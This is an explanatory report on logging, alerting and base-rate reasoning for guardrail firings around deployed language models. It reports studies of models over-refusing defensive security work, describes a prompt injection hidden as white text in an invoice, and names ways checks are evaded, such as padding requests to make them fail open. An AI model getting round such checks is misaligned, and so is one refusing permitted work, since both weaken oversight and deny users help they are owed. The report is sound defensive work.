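# Guardrail firings as detection signals: logging, alerting and audit for deployed language models

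## What a guardrail is and what happens when it fires

A guardrail is a check, separate from a language model's own training, that inspects the model's inputs, its outputs or what it tries to do with other software, and returns a verdict. Companies that build products on language models add guardrails because training alone does not prevent unwanted behavior. Users find jailbreaks, which are wordings that get the model to give help its developer trained it to withhold. Documents and web pages can also contain prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that the model may follow as if its user had typed them. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, describes a guardrail as a function that takes a piece of content and returns "allow" or "block", with the user seeing a stock apology instead of the model's answer after a block.

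Real products return more verdicts than those two. Any verdict other than "allow" counts as a firing, and a firing normally leaves a record. Operators install guardrails to block content, but a security team can also read the record as a sign that someone may be attacking the service.

### One request through the checks

Suppose a software company runs an assistant for small businesses that can search a customer's files and send email. A user types, "Find last month's unpaid invoices and send each client a reminder."

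An input guardrail checks the request before the model starts and finds nothing wrong. The model then proposes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named piece of software with given arguments. Here, the call is the file search. (A system that lets a model act through tools is called an agent.) A second check examines the call before it runs, for instance to make sure that the folder belongs to this customer. The search returns nine invoices. A third check can scan them before they reach the model, since any of them might contain a prompt injection. The model then proposes nine emails, and each passes the tool-call check. Finally, an output guardrail checks the closing message to the user.

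Microsoft offers these four checkpoints in Foundry, its platform for building on models: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The tool call and tool response checks apply only to agents and are still in preview. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also counts an agent's stored memory among the inputs that need checking. It notes that output checks add more delay than input checks because they can't run until the model has produced output.

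An operator has to switch on each checkpoint and can easily assume one is on when it isn't, so a step with no firings in the log may have no guardrail. In Foundry, an agent's own guardrail fully replaces the one on its underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail covers only input and output, its tool calls go unscanned. According to *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide to its agent toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. To check the steps in between, an operator has to attach guardrails to the tools themselves, which can run both before and after a tool executes.

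### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest guardrail is a rule, such as a pattern that matches phone numbers or a limit on how many people one email may go to. Rules run fast, and anyone can see why one fired, but Wang and colleagues note that fixed patterns miss new wordings. A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to score text as harmful or harmless. With enough training data, it can catch phrasings that nobody listed.

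The third kind uses another language model as a judge and gives it the policy in plain words. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a second agent screens messages to a customer-support agent, checking only whether the user wants help with maths homework. If so, the run stops. Judges are best at handling meaning and can explain their verdicts, but they need much more computation.

Judges have become faster, at least for short verdicts. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe the system that Uber runs in front of its customer-facing agents. They compared four designs, including a fine-tuned classifier and a lookup of similar past requests, and chose a judge with 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The judge receives a list of what the agent is for and emits a single token, allow or block. On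 one accelerator chip, with 5 to 50 requests a second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds. However, a one-token verdict lacks the explanation that makes judges attractive, so the record is less useful to anyone who later wants to learn from it.

Products often combine different kinds of guardrail. *guardscope* (2026) describes LlamaFirewall, which combines a jailbreak detector, a check that the agent's actions match its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. Wang and colleagues also cover checks that measure a model's internal activity while it works, but a company that rents a model over the internet cannot use these because it has no access to the model's internals.

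### The verdicts

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three responses to harmful content. "Block" replaces the content with a set message. "Mask", commonly called redaction, replaces a name or address with a tag and works only with the sensitive-information filters. "Detect" flags the content, letting it through but reporting the match. AWS recommends it as a trial mode before an operator turns on blocking. In AWS's sample record, a violence filter has matched with low confidence, and the action field reads "NONE". This match is still a firing, but a log search for blocks alone will miss it.

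A guardrail on tool calls can also return corrective feedback, since an agent can try again. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures with a matching set of guardrails, uses pass, block and corrective feedback as its verdicts. The agent uses the feedback to repair the call. If the retries run out, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends the whole history to a person. An agent that keeps making mistakes can therefore cause a run of firings without an attacker being involved. OpenAI's toolkit can also pause a sensitive call until a person approves or rejects it, though OpenAI classifies this as human review rather than a guardrail.

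How often a guardrail fires depends on a threshold that the operator sets, and vendors label the settings inconsistently. On AWS, a content filter at "high" strength blocks even low-confidence matches, so "high" means more firings. On Microsoft's platform, the setting is the severity at which a control starts to flag content, so "high" flags only the most severe content and means fewer firings.

### Blocks and refusals

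A model can also refuse a request itself because it was trained to. The user may notice no difference, since a block and a refusal can both appear as a polite message declining the request. The difference matters to the operator because a block comes from a separate component that can log it, while a refusal is ordinary text that usually isn't marked as a security event.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three responses that a developer using Claude models can receive. If a classifier intervenes while Claude is answering, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal" and names a policy category, such as cyber. If the input fails validation, the developer gets an error with the code 400. If Claude itself declines, the developer gets a normal reply containing the refusal. The "refusal" stop reason is confusingly named, because it marks a block by a guardrail, not a refusal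 by Claude itself. That block also arrives with the code 200, which means success, and Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates won't detect it.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), which tests models against their self-described policies, reports a case in which Microsoft Azure's filter blocked a prompt asking how to hunt down a human. The filter stopped the prompt before the model produced anything and returned an error 400. The study scored the case as a refusal but kept a separate field for the provider's filter. Operators could also keep such a field.

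True refusals have to be inferred from the wording of replies before they can be counted. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) searched for patterns such as "I can't help" and then had three people label 200 replies by hand. The patterns agreed with the majority label 80% of the time and flagged more replies as refusals than the people did. A security log that got one reply in five wrong would be a poor one, although that error rate is tolerable in a study of averages.

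A hostile request can pass through a service without any guardrail firing. This happens when the input guardrail allows the request, the model declines it, and the output guardrail allows the refusal because it is harmless. Still, guardrails and the model's own refusals tend to catch the same requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts and found that they caught the requests a model refuses 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as those it answers.

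### Firing, alert, incident

A user asks the small-business assistant to write an email that pretends to be from a bank and asks the reader to confirm a password. The input guardrail blocks the request, which counts as a firing. On its own, this firing may mean little, because people who train office staff to spot fraud also ask for such emails.

The account tries two more wordings within ten minutes, and the guardrail blocks both. The company has a rule that three blocks on one account within an hour trigger an alert to the analyst on duty. An alert is a notice sent to a person or an automatic responder when firings meet a stated rule, and it shows only that they met the rule.

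By the time the analyst opens the notice, someone using the account has tried a fourth wording, a courteous "account verification reminder". No guardrail fired, and the assistant wrote the email and sent it to sixty addresses. The analyst now has an incident, which is an event or group of events that someone has judged to have harmed or endangered the system or other people, and that therefore needs a response. The analyst found the fourth request because the three failed attempts before it had set off guardrails.

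Commercial security tools already link the first two steps. According to AWS's *BedrockGuardrailDetails*, a finding in GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, can list the guardrail filters that matched and show whether the guardrail intervened.

The last step, deciding whether an event is an incident, takes judgement. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. They add that it often takes further analysis to tell whether a harmful event is an incident. Their definition of an incident, which comes from federal law, includes a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of an acceptable use policy. Read literally, it might cover even the first request for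 a fake bank email. If a busy service opened an incident for every such request, its staff would soon stop taking incidents seriously, which is a good reason to keep the word for cases that a person has reviewed and found to matter.

### Three rates and an invented deployment

The detection rate is the share of harmful requests on which the guardrail fires. Wang and colleagues report the share of attacks that get through, which they call the "pass guardrail rate". Pal and colleagues report a similar "false-approved rate", which also counts approved requests that are harmless but outside the agent's job. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests on which the guardrail fires. The base rate is the share of all requests, or of all accounts, that are hostile, and it does not depend on the guardrail.

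An operator cannot get a guardrail's error rates from the log, which only records how often it fired. Pal and colleagues note that block rates point to cases worth investigating but do not estimate false positives. To measure errors, someone has to use examples whose true labels are known, or take a sample and judge it. The results depend on the traffic used. Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production, but on the same team's benchmark, the best configuration wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages and wrongly approved 4.7% of those it should have stopped.

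The worked examples in later sections all use one deployment:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Requests per day | 100,000 |
| Accounts | 5,000, each sending 20 requests a day |
| Hostile accounts | 5 |
| Base rate | 0.1% of accounts, and 0.1% of requests |
| Detection rate | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% |

The deployment is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The two base rates agree only because the five hostile accounts send only harmful requests and the other 4,995 send none. Real attackers have no reason to follow that pattern. The guardrail's performance is plausible. In Uber's comparison of candidate models, the one that Pal and colleagues deployed let through 15% of a general set of adversarial requests and approved 99 to 100% of benign ones.

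A guardrail firing can stop a request in a fraction of a second. It can also give someone information about the sender, who in this deployment can make up to nineteen more requests that day. The rest of this report covers that second use.

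## What to record about each firing

The analyst in the fake bank email case found the fourth request because the log linked three earlier blocks to the same account within the same hour. A log that recorded only "blocked" three times would not have helped. How much an operator can learn from a firing depends on what the system recorded at the time, because missing fields often can't be filled in later.

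### An example record

Suppose the small-business assistant is working on the request about unpaid invoices. The file search returns nine invoices, and one of them contains a line of white text telling the assistant to forward all the customer's files to an outside address. The check on tool responses detects the line and keeps that invoice from the model. The record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
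|---|---|
| Time | 2026-10-06, 14:03:22.418 UTC |
| Request ID | req-58213 |
| Session ID | ses-0417 |
| User ID (pseudonymous) | user-7c41 |
| Model version | assistant-model, 15 September 2026 |
| Guardrail version | file-scanner 3.2 |
| Policy version | injection-policy 14, enforced |
| Category | Prompt injection |
| Score and threshold | 0.91, threshold 0.80 |
| Verdict | Block |
| Action taken | Withheld the file from the model |
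| Check status | Completed in 41 ms |
| Source of the text | Tool result: file search, invoice-0093.pdf |
| Text | Pointer to a restricted store: text-99120 |

### Who, when and which version

The time lets an investigator place the firing among other events, such as a sign-in from a new country or an email that the assistant sent a minute later. The request ID connects the firing to everything else the assistant did for that request. The session ID groups the requests in one conversation, so an analyst can see whether someone reworded a prompt after a block. The user ID connects conversations and is needed to count repeated firings. A pseudonym (a code kept apart from the person's real name) is enough for counting, as long as the same person always gets the same code.

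Some of these fields may be empty. According to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, the default engine in its NeMo Guardrails library includes user and session IDs only when the application supplies them. If it doesn't, the operator may not notice until the first investigation.

The version fields help when firings double overnight. Either users have changed their behavior or the operator has changed the system, and an analyst who can't see the versions may spend a day looking for an attack that didn't happen. The model, the guardrail and the policy each need their own version because they can change separately. A version number is useful only if it always refers to the same thing. Pal and colleagues explain that at Uber, applying a list of permitted and forbidden requests to an agent creates a fixed copy, which doesn't change when the original is edited. An analyst can therefore recover the wording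 the judge was using when it blocked something.

### Category, score and action

The category helps an operator send the firing to the right person, since a prompt injection and a message about self-harm call for different responses. One request can match several categories. Elastic, a log-search and security company, publishes a ready-made search called *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request*, which looks for blocked requests that matched more than one policy.

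A record with several matches must keep each category together with its own score. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* reads categories and confidence levels from two separate fields and expands each into rows. If a blocked request matched violence with high confidence and insults with low confidence, the expansion produces all four combinations, so the search counts a high-confidence match for insults that never occurred. Microsoft's tracing library for agents avoids this by recording each finding as a separate event with its own category, severity and score.

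Each record should include the guardrail's score, so that an analyst can see how far the request was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, a firing with a score of 0.81 is more doubtful than one with a score of 0.99. The record should also include the threshold, because operators change it, and a request that scored 0.81 last month may have been allowed under the setting at the time.

The verdict and the action belong in separate fields because a guardrail can judge a request unsafe and still let it through. The guardrail product described in Datadog's *Triage and Investigate AI Guard Signals* records its evaluation, ALLOW or DENY, in one field and whether it blocked anything in another. If an operator has configured a service to detect threats without blocking them, a DENY can appear beside "blocked: false". An analyst who reads only the first field would think the attack had failed.

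### The source and the text

In the example record, the user is probably the victim, since someone else wrote the malicious invoice and the user only asked the assistant to send reminders. If the log left out where the content came from, a business that receives many such invoices would look like a persistent attacker, and an automatic rule might suspend its account. Datadog's records show whether content came from a model or an external tool, and an operator can filter them by the tool's name. Recording the file itself is even better, because the same invoice may have reached other customers.

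Nobody can check whether a guardrail was right to fire without the text that triggered it. But the text may contain private information, so an operator may prefer to store it separately, restrict access to it more tightly, and delete it sooner than the rest of the record. The record then holds a pointer to the text. It can also hold a hash, a short code computed from the text, which lets an analyst find exact copies after the text has been deleted. A hash won't match a reworded copy, because changing even one character changes the code.

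NeMo Guardrails leaves text capture off by default, and in the library's newer, experimental engine this removes the stated reason for a block as well as the text. Even with capture on, the output field for a blocked request contains the refusal message that the user received, not the model's original answer. To find that answer, an investigator has to look at the separate field that holds the guardrail's own input.

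### Allowed requests and near-misses

On an average day, the guardrail in the invented deployment fires about 280 times, on 80 of the 100 harmful requests and about 200 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Suppose it fires 560 times the next day. Harmful requests may have risen to about 450, or the service may have handled 200,000 requests with the usual mix. An operator who records only firings can't tell which. To calculate a firing rate, the operator also has to record how many times the guardrail ran, including every time it allowed something.

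The firing rate per request can differ from the rate per check because one request can involve several checks. The original version of the invoice request could involve 21: one on the user's message, ten on tool calls, nine on the files and one on the closing message. If the operator adds a checkpoint, firings per request may rise while firings per check stay the same.

A simple counter is enough for most allowed requests. Elastic's *Amazon Bedrock* describes how the company's software collects data from Amazon's platform, including running counts of guardrail calls and of calls where the guardrail intervened (six and three in one sample record). Operators should check what such counts include. BrowserStack's *Monitor guardrail decisions* describes the testing company's guardrail dashboard, where the "Triggered" figure counts blocks and redactions but the "Guardrail Triggers" filter matches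 any request with a guardrail decision, including a pass.

Counters can't reveal near-misses, which are requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose an attacker tries three wordings of the same request and they score 0.91, 0.85 and 0.78. With a threshold of 0.80, the guardrail blocks the first two and allows the third, so a log of firings omits the attempt that succeeded. If the log also keeps scores for allowed requests, an analyst can see the third attempt and how it follows from the first two. Before lowering the threshold to 0.70, an operator can also use these scores to work out how many extra firings the change would have caused last week.

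Storing a score for every check takes little space, and the operator can store text only for requests near the threshold. Some guardrails produce no score. The telemetry fields that Pal and colleagues list for Uber's one-token judge don't include a score. Such a system could log the probability the model gave its chosen token, but the operator would have to test whether that probability tracks how harmful a request is.

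### Checks that did not run

A guardrail may time out or crash. The operator must decide in advance whether the request then goes ahead (failing open) or stops (failing closed). In either case the guardrail has returned no verdict, and the operator should record that in the log.

Suppose the guardrail in the invented deployment fails open for six hours while requests arrive at a steady rate. About 25,000 requests go through unchecked, and the day's firings drop from 280 to about 210, which looks like a quiet day on a chart of firings.

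BrowserStack records four outcomes for each check: passed, redacted, blocked and "failed_open", which means that the guardrail could not evaluate the content and the call went ahead anyway. The dashboard shows the total number of decisions, the share of checks that were skipped, and a reason for each skip, such as a judge that timed out, missing credentials, a server outage or content that was too large. Skips caused by large content deserve particular attention because a user can trigger them. An attacker who learns that very long messages skip the check can pad a harmful request to avoid it.

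Uber's system rejects prompts above 4,096 tokens before they reach the guardrail model, and monitors these rejections separately. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1% were over the limit. At that rate, the invented deployment would reject 2,100 requests a day for length, more than seven times the number of firings. If the operator logged these rejections as ordinary blocks, the guardrail's firings would be hard to find among them.

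Gaps in logging are harder to notice when the software treats missing data as normal. In NVIDIA's newer engine, the "stop" field is true when a check blocks a request and absent when the check passes. The field may also be absent when a check crashes, but the engine marks that record as an error, so any count of passes has to exclude errors. The engine also discards every record without warning if the application hasn't set up a destination for them.

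Users sometimes call a model without a guardrail. Bedrock's logs, as Elastic stores them, contain a guardrail ID only if a guardrail ran. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* flags users who call models without one. Operators can also test the whole path from request to log by sending a known bad phrase every few minutes and raising an alert if no firing appears in the log.

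### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the system applies a new policy to real traffic and logs the results without acting on them. The operator can then find out whether the policy may block many legitimate requests before it affects customers. AWS's "Detect" setting can serve this purpose. An operator can also keep enforcing the old policy while the new one runs in shadow. Each record must show whether the policy was enforced or in shadow, so that analysts don't mistake hypothetical blocks for real ones.

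Uber tests a new policy on three sets of examples before it affects users: one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and borderline cases, and one of samples from live traffic. If the policy meets the thresholds on all three and passes review, it runs in shadow on a sample of production traffic, where the team compares its verdicts with those of the active policy. It then starts blocking requests in a limited rollout. The team uses the same fixed copy of the policy throughout, so it enforces what it tested, and it can return to the previous copy if something goes wrong.

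A policy's firing rate may change once enforcement begins, even if the policy was accurate in shadow mode. Users don't see shadow blocks, so they don't reword their requests in response. When they do see blocks, attackers will probe the policy and confused customers will try again.

### What Uber records, and why block rates mislead

Uber's guardrail records every interaction, including those it allows. Each record contains the decision, the agent's identifier, whether the check was on an input or an output, the policy version, the time the check took and the final outcome. For each agent, the team tracks how often the guardrail allows and blocks requests, and the spread of response times. The routine metrics leave out the text of prompts and responses, and the team keeps only limited samples for debugging and refinement.

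These fields help a team maintain and improve a guardrail. They are less useful for investigating an attacker, because the published list doesn't include a user ID, a category or the source of the text. The list may be incomplete, but other operators shouldn't copy it as published as a template for security logging.

Pal and colleagues warn that neither block rates nor disagreements between the shadow and active policies measure errors. In the invented deployment, the guardrail fires about 280 times a day. A much worse guardrail that detected only 50% of harmful requests and fired on 0.23% of harmless ones would fire about as often, so the operator couldn't distinguish the two from the daily total alone.

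Comparing two policies isn't enough to find actual errors, because either could be wrong when they disagree and both could be wrong when they agree. To find errors in production traffic, Uber gives a stronger model the agent's rules and the interaction but hides the guardrail's verdict. Independent review then covers the cases where this model and the guardrail disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree, because a harmful request that both models missed would otherwise never reach a reviewer.

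### Two logging schemas

A purchased guardrail usually comes with its own log fields, which rarely match the example record exactly. Elastic's fields for Bedrock come close. Each request's record has fields for the request, user and model IDs, the guardrail ID, the policy name, the violation code, the confidence level, a score with its threshold, the action taken, and the full prompt and answer. The list is so broad, even including sentiment and readability scores, that an operator should check real records before relying on any one field. The guardrail's version appears only in the separate totals, so it is hard to tell which version blocked a particular request.

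OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common names for monitoring data, so that records from one company's software make sense in another's. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists names for conversations, models, tool calls and evaluation results, but has no field for guardrails. An operator could store a guardrail's verdict as an evaluation result, which has a name, a score, a label and an explanation. But the same fields also hold quality ratings such as "relevant", so a search for firings would have to exclude those.

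Microsoft has built its own guardrail span on top of OpenTelemetry. The span is nested under the operation that the guardrail protects, such as a model or tool call, and several guardrails can add spans to the same operation. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* lists the fields for each finding, including an optional policy version.

| What an investigator needs | Bedrock fields in Elastic | OpenTelemetry | Microsoft's guardrail span |
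|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No field | Conversation ID | Conversation ID, optional |
| Guardrail | Guardrail ID | No field | Guardrail name |
| Policy or guardrail version | Only in separate totals | No field | Policy version, optional |
| Category | Violation code | No dedicated field | Risk category |
| Score | Score and threshold | Evaluation score | Risk score, optional |
| Verdict | Policy action | Evaluation label | Decision and optional reason |
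| Text | Prompt and answer | Input and output messages | Only if switched on |

OpenTelemetry's names may still change. Boyu Wang's article for the software company TrueFoundry, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August, the conventions were still marked as in development and had no official release.

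Changes to field names have already caused mismatches. Elastic's field list for Bedrock uses "gen_ai.prompt" for the user's request, a name OpenTelemetry has since deprecated. A detection rule that searches for the old name will miss records that use the new one, and may not produce an error. NVIDIA advises its users to pin the version of the OpenTelemetry software they run and to read the release notes before upgrading. Operators should also rerun their detection rules on a known firing after each upgrade to check that the rules still find it.

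## What a single firing is evidence of

An analyst who opens the record of one firing, knowing nothing else about the account, might reason as follows:

1. The guardrail fires mostly on attacks.
2. The guardrail fired on this request.
3. Therefore, this request is probably an attack.

The first premise can mean that an attack is far more likely than a harmless request to set off the guardrail, which is true in the invented deployment (80% against 0.2%). It can also mean that most firings come from attacks, which is false there. The conclusion depends on the second meaning, but a guardrail's detection and false positive rates establish only the first.

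The two are easy to confuse in test results because test sets contain so many attacks. *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a comparison of prompt-injection detectors, uses a mixture in which 88.2% of the examples are attacks. If a detector fired at random on that mixture, about 88% of its firings would be correct.

### Bayes' rule for one firing

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a request is hostile once the guardrail has fired on it:

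P(hostile, given a firing) = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

In the invented deployment, 80 of the roughly 280 firings a day are on hostile requests, so an analyst who treated every firing as an attack would be right about 29% of the time.

The firing is still strong evidence that the request was hostile. Before it, the odds of that were 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, is 400, so the firing raises the odds to 400 to 999, or about 1 to 2.5. Hostile requests are so rare that even after a 400-fold increase in the odds, the request is more likely not hostile than hostile.

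In the next table, the guardrail stays the same and only the base rate changes. The top row uses the test mixture in *From Detection to Decision*.

| Base rate | Firings on hostile requests | Firings on harmless requests | Share of firings that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.2% | 70,560 | 24 | 99.97% |
| 1% | 800 | 198 | 80% |
| 0.1% (invented deployment) | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 200 | 4% |

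If hostile requests were ten times rarer than in the invented deployment, 24 of every 25 firings would be false alarms. Real operators rarely know their base rate, so they can't be sure which row describes their deployment.

They may not know their likelihood ratio either. When *From Detection to Decision* set its detectors to flag 1% of harmless prompts, they caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. A firing from the best detector would multiply the odds of an attack by 12.5, and a firing from the worst would slightly lower those odds.

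An operator who tests on unrepresentative harmless text will also get the false positive rate wrong. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used a tidy collection of written instructions to set one jailbreak detector's threshold so that it would flag 5% of harmless prompts. Depending on the model it protected, the detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real chatbot users, which is 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. If the invented guardrail's 0.2% false positive rate were too low by the same factors, the hostile share of firings would fall from 29% to between 7% and 15%.

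### Axelsson's result

Security researchers already knew about this problem in 1999, when Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied Bayes' rule to software that detects computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting a test without considering how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion.

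Even if the software caught every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The detection rate matters much less. If it fell from 100% to 70%, the share of real alarms at the lower false alarm rate would fall only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that such software is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognize intrusions.

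The same is true of the invented guardrail. Raising its detection rate from 80% to 100% would increase the hostile share of firings from 29% to 33%. Halving its false positive rate would increase that share to 44%.

A year later, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* compared the 1-in-100,000 standard with published tests. Several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to the standard. This longer version also cites studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Axelsson found no such experiments on security staff, and his intrusion numbers were assumptions. But if security staff react the same way, most would distrust the invented guardrail, since 71% of its firings are false alarms.

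### A rate from production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a real figure to compare with the invented one. It describes a guardrail that Anthropic built to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that uses little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The guardrail then bases its decision on a weighted combination of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

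Anthropic ran this system in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The invented guardrail fires on 0.28%. The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for an earlier system, but its comparison table lists the previous generation at 0.073%, so the improvement may be much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

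The 0.05% counts flags on harmful and harmless queries together, so it is not a false positive rate. Even if every flag had been a mistake, the false positive rate would have been only about 0.05%, a quarter of the invented guardrail's. If the system caught 80% of harmful queries, the base rate of harmful queries was at most about 0.06%. A low base rate is unsurprising because few people ask a chatbot about weapons of mass destruction. A guardrail with a broader policy would probably fire more often.

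The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, 110 times as much as the whole system flagged. Each of these escalations can multiply the odds that a request is harmful by 18 at most, so a log that recorded them as firings would be nearly useless for judging single requests.

### Firings without an attacker

The calculation so far treats each request as either hostile or harmless. For a real firing, whether the text contains something harmful is a separate question from whether the account holder is attacking anyone.

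| Cause of the firing | Is the text harmful? | Is the account holder hostile? |
|---|---|---|
| Security professional at work | Usually not, but it looks harmful | No |
| Curious user | Often | Usually not |
| The company's own red team | Yes | No |
| Policy update that blocks ordinary text | No | No |
| Hidden instruction in a retrieved document | Yes | Usually not |

Security professionals use the same words as attackers. Campbell's *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026) examines 2,390 real exchanges from a college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Students received outright refusals in 12.2% of all exchanges and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware. Refusal was 2.72 times as likely when a prompt contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the student had explained that the work was defensive. Cloudflare's *Project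 Glasswing* (2026) describes similar resistance from Anthropic's Mythos Preview when Cloudflare used the model to look for vulnerabilities in its own code.

Guardrails, like the models above, can mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 harmless prompts on security and related topics from public datasets. The detector that did best on their ordinary test data flagged 31% of these prompts, compared with 1.2% of ordinary harmless ones. A firing from this detector therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about three at most on security-related text, but could multiply them by as much as 80 on ordinary text. High scores can also be false alarms. In one run on a larger set of similar harmless prompts, 32% scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke errors, so these rates would be too high for general traffic,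 but they may be about right for a customer that sells security training.

An analyst can check what business the customer is in and whether it owns the systems it asks about. A stated role is weak evidence because an attacker can claim the same one. A contract that the operator verified before the firing is much stronger evidence. Misjudging customers can also drive them away. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that guardrails and refusals are pushing security vendors toward using several models or hosting their own.

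Sometimes a firing is useful evidence about the material a professional was examining. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* suggests that defenders can treat a guardrail's reaction as a clue to a security problem and then investigate.

**A curious user** sees a jailbreak on social media and pastes it into the assistant to find out whether it works. The text may be identical to an attacker's, in which case no guardrail could tell the two apart from that request alone. The analyst has to look at what the user wanted from the jailbreak, since a request to say something rude is different from a request for a working password-stealing page that imitates a named bank. The user's next few requests also help, because most curious people lose interest.

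Some curious users trigger a guardrail only by going off-topic. Pal and colleagues explain that Uber's guardrail can be set to reject requests outside an agent's job, even though these may be entirely benign. For example, a customer could cause a firing by asking a ride-booking assistant for a soup recipe. The category field should show that the request was off-topic if the operator gives such requests their own category.

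Firings can also come from the company's own red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts on the system described above. If a red team sent just 1,000 harmful requests through the invented deployment in a day, the guardrail would fire on about 800 of them. The share of firings triggered by harmful text would rise from 29% to 81%, while the share caused by real attackers would fall to 7%.

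Testers should register their accounts, dates and methods beforehand so that their firings can be labelled in the log. The analyst should still check with the team about anything outside the agreed plan, because an intruder could take over a test account.

A policy update can make a guardrail fire on harmless requests. Axelsson warned in 1999 against adding any rule with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity, including kinds of activity unknown when the rule was written. Suppose the small-business assistant gets a stricter harassment policy that blocks payment reminders containing the words "final notice". If this affects 1% of harmless requests, it adds about 1,000 firings a day, and the hostile share of all firings drops to 6%. The policy version in the record points to the cause. The analyst can confirm it by running the blocked text through the previous version, if the operator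 kept both the text and that version.

**A hidden instruction in a retrieved document.** The guardrail correctly detected an attack when it caught the white text in the invoice, but the user was the victim. The source field in the record shows that the text came from a file, although that doesn't always rule out the user as the attacker. If the user uploaded the file, the analyst should ask who wrote it, because an attacker can put instructions in their own document to avoid the check on typed messages.

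The source of the problem can be hard to identify when the guardrail fires later in the process. Pal and colleagues note that Uber's guardrail may block a bad answer caused by injected text but doesn't inspect the steps between the user's request and that answer. Its record would contain a harmless question followed by a blocked answer, so the analyst would have to search the tool logs for the document that contained the injected text.

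The document may also be harmless. Shire and Kim reformatted harmless prompts, for example by wrapping them in JSON (a data format that tools often return) or burying them in other text. The detector that had flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts flagged 81% of the reformatted ones. Many of these prompts already mentioned security, so invoices would probably be flagged less often, but an operator should measure the false positive rate on files separately from the rate on typed messages.

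Even a correct firing does not show whether the agent obeyed the hidden instruction. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs, 38.7% of harmless runs that resembled attacks, and 21.8% of runs in which an attack had failed. At an attack rate of 2%, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Those false alerts include failed attacks, which a security team may well want to know about. An operator who reports a false positive rate should therefore first define what counts as a true positive.

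### What further evidence adds

Further evidence changes the odds in the same way as the firing did. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the account is one day old, as are 30% of hostile accounts but only 1% of harmless ones. This evidence has a likelihood ratio of 30, so it turns odds of 1 to 2.5 into 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. If the account belonged to a customer of six years instead, the odds would fall.

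This multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that a harmless request that triggers one is no more likely than other harmless requests to trigger the other. Two guardrails that both react to the word "exploit" provide little more evidence than one. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Agreement between guardrails that work differently is therefore probably stronger evidence than agreement between similar ones.

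How much evidence an operator needs depends on the response. A 29% chance of an attack can justify blocking one request, which a harmless user can reword, but not suspending the account. If the invented deployment suspended every account at its first firing, it would cut off nearly 200 harmless customers on the first day to stop five hostile ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later response to the base-rate problem, proposes waiting-time policies instead of either acting on every signal or ignoring signals. For a guardrail, the easiest further evidence to get is often another firing from the same account, which the next section covers.

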